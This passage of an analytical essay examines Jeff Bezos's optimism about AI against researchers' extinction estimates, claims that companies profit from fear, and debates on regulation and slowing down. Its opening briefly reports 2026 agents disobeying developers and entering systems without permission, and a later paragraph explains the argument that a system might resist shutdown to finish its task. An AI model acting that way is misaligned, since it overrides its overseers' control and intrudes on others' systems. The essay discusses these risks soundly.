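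In 2026 some agents also acted against their developers' instructions and entered computer systems without permission. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity. They matter to Bezos's argument because he had pictured a period of benefits before AI with agency arrived, and that period turned out to be short. The ability to work toward a goal for hours makes agents useful but also makes their mistakes and disobedience more serious.

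Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly expected agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, and twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would happen once AI research was automated, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Experimental systems can already test changes to themselves, including some that make them better at finding further changes, but this does not show that general intelligence will speed up on its own (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

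### What experts now estimate

The broadest recent evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and others of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe humanity out or permanently strip it of power. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The question, as Alexander quotes it, didn't specify a time frame.

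In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to extinction, which he called "ridiculously high".

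Christiano has recently avoided percentages. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that in November he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover need not mean extinction. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gave a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 20 percent chance that most humans die in that time. Lists of experts' estimates often show his 46 percent beside other people's figures for extinction.

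Some critics distrust all such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, but Bezos had no such data either, and his "much more likely" is also a statement about probability. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes the narrower complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey framed its questions in a way that promotes the extinction view.

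LeCun, who now runs an AI company, rejects the fear that AI will destroy humanity. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. This is a good answer to the films but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a system could resist its makers without wanting power, because it can't finish its task if they switch it off. LeCun expects engineers to prevent this by building in safe objectives and limits. So far, they train these into their models without a reliable way to check what the models have learned.

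## The response, and what Bezos said before and since

The press treated AI as one topic among many in a long interview. GeekWire led with Bezos's line about discoveries and gave his hopes for humanity one sentence, while Mollman left AI out. BreezyScroll covered both subjects and contrasted Bezos's optimism with Musk's alarm. But it merged two of Bezos's remarks when it reported that better medicines and tools might secure humanity's long-term survival. Bezos had mentioned the medicines only as something to expect before general AI arrives.

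A year later, a journalist cited Bezos's remark about AI saving us as evidence in a different dispute, over whether technology companies spread fear of extinction because it is good for business.

### Do companies profit from the fear?

Some critics think AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to put off regulation. Others think the executives want to distract people from the harm AI already does. The theory became popular on the left, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of it. In December 2024 Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and capitalism, proposed a test. If the fear served the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should be spreading it.

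Most heads of big technology companies were playing down the danger of AI, and Lovely quoted Bezos's answer to Fridman alongside similar statements from his peers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, had answered "more hysterical". Lovely found that only Musk, among the people then running a big technology company, had said explicitly that AI could end humanity.

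This is good evidence about the giants, but they were already rich and did not need a frightening story to attract money. Younger companies such as OpenAI did need investors. A reader pointed out in the comments that OpenAI had begun as a safety organization. To this reader, Altman seemed to have played up the risk of extinction to win funding and support, then dropped the subject once safety got in the way of profit. The reader doubted that everyone had done this but thought it had happened at least once. Lovely largely agreed, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015.

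Alexander returned to the theory in October 2026, after the companies' warnings had grown louder, and called it clearly false. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, as are people who gave up money to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He also points out that Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 Amodei was worrying in public about an arms race between AI developers. Finally, Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

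The dates are strong evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere. A sincere fear can still be useful to a company, so critics could stop alleging a plot and still complain about who benefits.

None of this rules out that Bezos's calm comes from his business interests. Lovely remarked that the soothing statements were "just what you'd expect from corporate executives", and if alarm is bad for Amazon's business, calm is presumably good for it. One way to judge his motive is to look at how long he has held the view.

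### From overlords to labor shortages

The Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters* (2018) shows that Bezos held this view by 20 April 2018, when he spoke at a leadership forum in Texas. There he dismissed the idea of an AI overlord as overhyped. Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk; Says AI More Likely to Help Than Hurt* gives his reason. Even if people built an AI that could set its own goals, he thought it unlikely that its "first instincts would be to exterminate us", and more likely that it would help. Beebom also reports that Musk had recently said an AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity. Bezos's point about instincts doesn't answer this, or the similar argument that Yudkowsky and Soares later made.

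He was more worried about people. The business news site PYMNTS reports that he found autonomous weapons "extremely scary" and wanted an international treaty on them, similar to the Geneva Conventions. He also mentioned smart weapons to Fridman, but not the treaty.

In 2018, Bezos also called the fear of mass unemployment "unimaginative" and said he expected automation to improve the quality of work, according to CIO Dive. PYMNTS reported that he gave massage therapists and dog psychiatrists as examples of jobs that would have astonished a farmer in 1918.

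Bezos had already said most of what he told Fridman at least five years earlier. The idea that language models are discoveries was newer, and it fits awkwardly with the rest. In 2018 he said there was no need to worry about general AI "today", because the technology of the time could produce only systems built for specific tasks. By 2023 he was describing systems whose capabilities constantly surprised their makers. He had become more willing to call the debate valid, but his forecast had hardly changed.

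In October 2025, Bezos told an audience in Turin that AI was in an "industrial bubble". Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*, reports that he compared it to biotechnology in the 1990s, when investors lost heavily but society kept the drugs the companies had invented. He expected the same from AI, with "gigantic" benefits to society. The comparison is reasonable for financial losses, because investors bear most of them and everyone can share in the gains. It doesn't apply to the dangers he had discussed with Fridman, because a failure that kills people doesn't harm only those who chose to invest.

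By 2026, Bezos was mostly discussing AI's effect on jobs. In May, shortly after students booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for mentioning AI in a graduation speech, the interviewer Andrew Ross Sorkin mentioned to Bezos that some people were very fearful about AI. "I think those people are dead wrong," Bezos replied, according to the transcript published by CNBC (2026). This sounds much harsher than "it is a valid debate", but Sorkin had not said what these people feared. When the two returned to the subject, they talked about jobs, and extinction did not come up.

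Bezos told Sorkin that a software engineer with AI is like someone who has been digging out a basement with a shovel and is about to get a bulldozer. He expected productivity to rise so much that food and housing would become cheaper. He expected many couples to then live on one income, with one partner leaving work and employers running short of staff. But AI may also let employers do the same work with fewer people. A shortage would follow only if people left work by choice faster than employers cut jobs, and people can afford to leave only if the savings from AI reach them.

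He gave a second reason in June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He said people have "endless" things they want to do and AI will remove the barriers that hold them back, so demand for human effort will grow. BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026) calls the appearance "highly optimistic". Gioino (2026), in *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'*, points out that he did not discuss the current layoffs. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month, and lists Amazon among the companies that have named AI as a reason for cuts. Bezos had told Sorkin that Amazon's layoffs were "not because of AI".

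The Goldman Sachs figure is roughly 0.1 percent of the American labor force per year. That is painful for the people affected, but too small to settle either way what will happen over a decade or two.

He repeated the forecast in an interview on Fox News's *Special Report*, which Fox News Radio dates to 7 October. Fore (2026), in *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households are on*, reports him saying that some people will decide they can support a family by working three days a week, and that "It's going to be difficult to hire people". In 2018 he had argued only that new jobs would replace the old ones, but now he was predicting more work than people would be willing to do.

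### Knives, planes and drugs

In May, Bezos said prices would fall if "we let this technology play out" and did not "hamstring it with regulation too early", but he didn't say how long to wait before regulating it.

He was more specific on CNBC on 11 June, when he compared AI and its data centers to knives. *Jeff Bezos Says Outlawing Data Centers Isn't a Solution to AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying "You don't want to accidentally outlaw the knife" because some people misuse it. He also called a good deal of regulation reasonable, citing the US agencies that oversee aircraft and medicines. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese site, adds that he wanted regulators to focus on how people use AI.

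These examples imply different approaches to regulation. A knife does nothing until someone picks it up, so the comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, much like his remarks to Fridman. But the aviation and drug agencies don't wait for misuse. They require manufacturers to show that an aircraft or a drug is safe enough before it carries passengers or goes on sale. If governments treated powerful AI models the same way, developers would need permission to release them, which few people in the industry would consider light-touch regulation.

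### What Bezos stands to gain

Bezos told Sorkin that he spends his time at Amazon on AI, and most of his time at Blue Origin too. According to Fore, Amazon plans more than $200 billion in capital spending in 2026, largely because of data centers. It also sells AI services to other companies and owns part of Anthropic, to which it had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Blue Origin hopes to put data centers in space, and its latest funding round reportedly valued it at $140 billion.

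His most direct interest is Project Prometheus, which is building what he calls an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools for designing physical objects such as jet engines. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he had become its co-chief executive, alongside the scientist Vik Bajaj. It was his biggest operational role since he stepped down as head of Amazon in 2021. Prometheus started with $6.2 billion, and Bezos was the largest backer. GeekWire (2026) reports that Prometheus announced another $12 billion in June 2026, at a valuation of about $41 billion, and that he put in more of his own money. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) lists JPMorgan and BlackRock among the other investors.

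Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from these interests. Futurism called his condition about early regulation a "convenient catch", while the Miami Herald wrote more favorably that he was "funding" the argument about jobs as well as making it. His investments suggest he means what he says about productivity, but they are much weaker evidence that he is right about safety, because an investor can expect a technology to make money and still be wrong about the harm it may do to other people.

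A motive doesn't refute an argument, and the timing helps Bezos to some extent. *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he first invested in Prometheus in late 2024, so that investment can't explain what he said to Fridman a year earlier or what he said in 2018. His interest in Amazon might explain both, since in 2018 he was still running the company, which CIO Dive described at the time as one of the most aggressive adopters of robots and automation. Amodei's remarks of 2013 are better evidence of sincerity, because Amodei had no such business to protect.

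A speaker's motive also matters more when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check whether AI could help prevent a nuclear war without knowing who suggested it. But Bezos gave little support for his claim that AI is "much more likely" to save humanity than destroy it, so listeners who accept it are mostly trusting his judgment, and it is fair to ask what he stands to gain.

### The call to slow down

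On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and proposing a three-part plan for regulating the industry. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and Hassabis also backed the call. Musk had signed the pause letter of March 2023, but Altman had criticized it, so his support was a considerable change.

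Others were hostile. President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) said that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country".

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objected to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. Critics can therefore attribute Amodei's alarm to a commercial motive about as easily as they can Bezos's calm.

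A slowdown would cost Amazon money, because it invests in Anthropic and builds data centers. Bezos has made no known comment on Amodei's proposal. Less than four weeks after the essay appeared, he told Fox News that AI was "a good thing for society" and that the boom was "tricky for investors".
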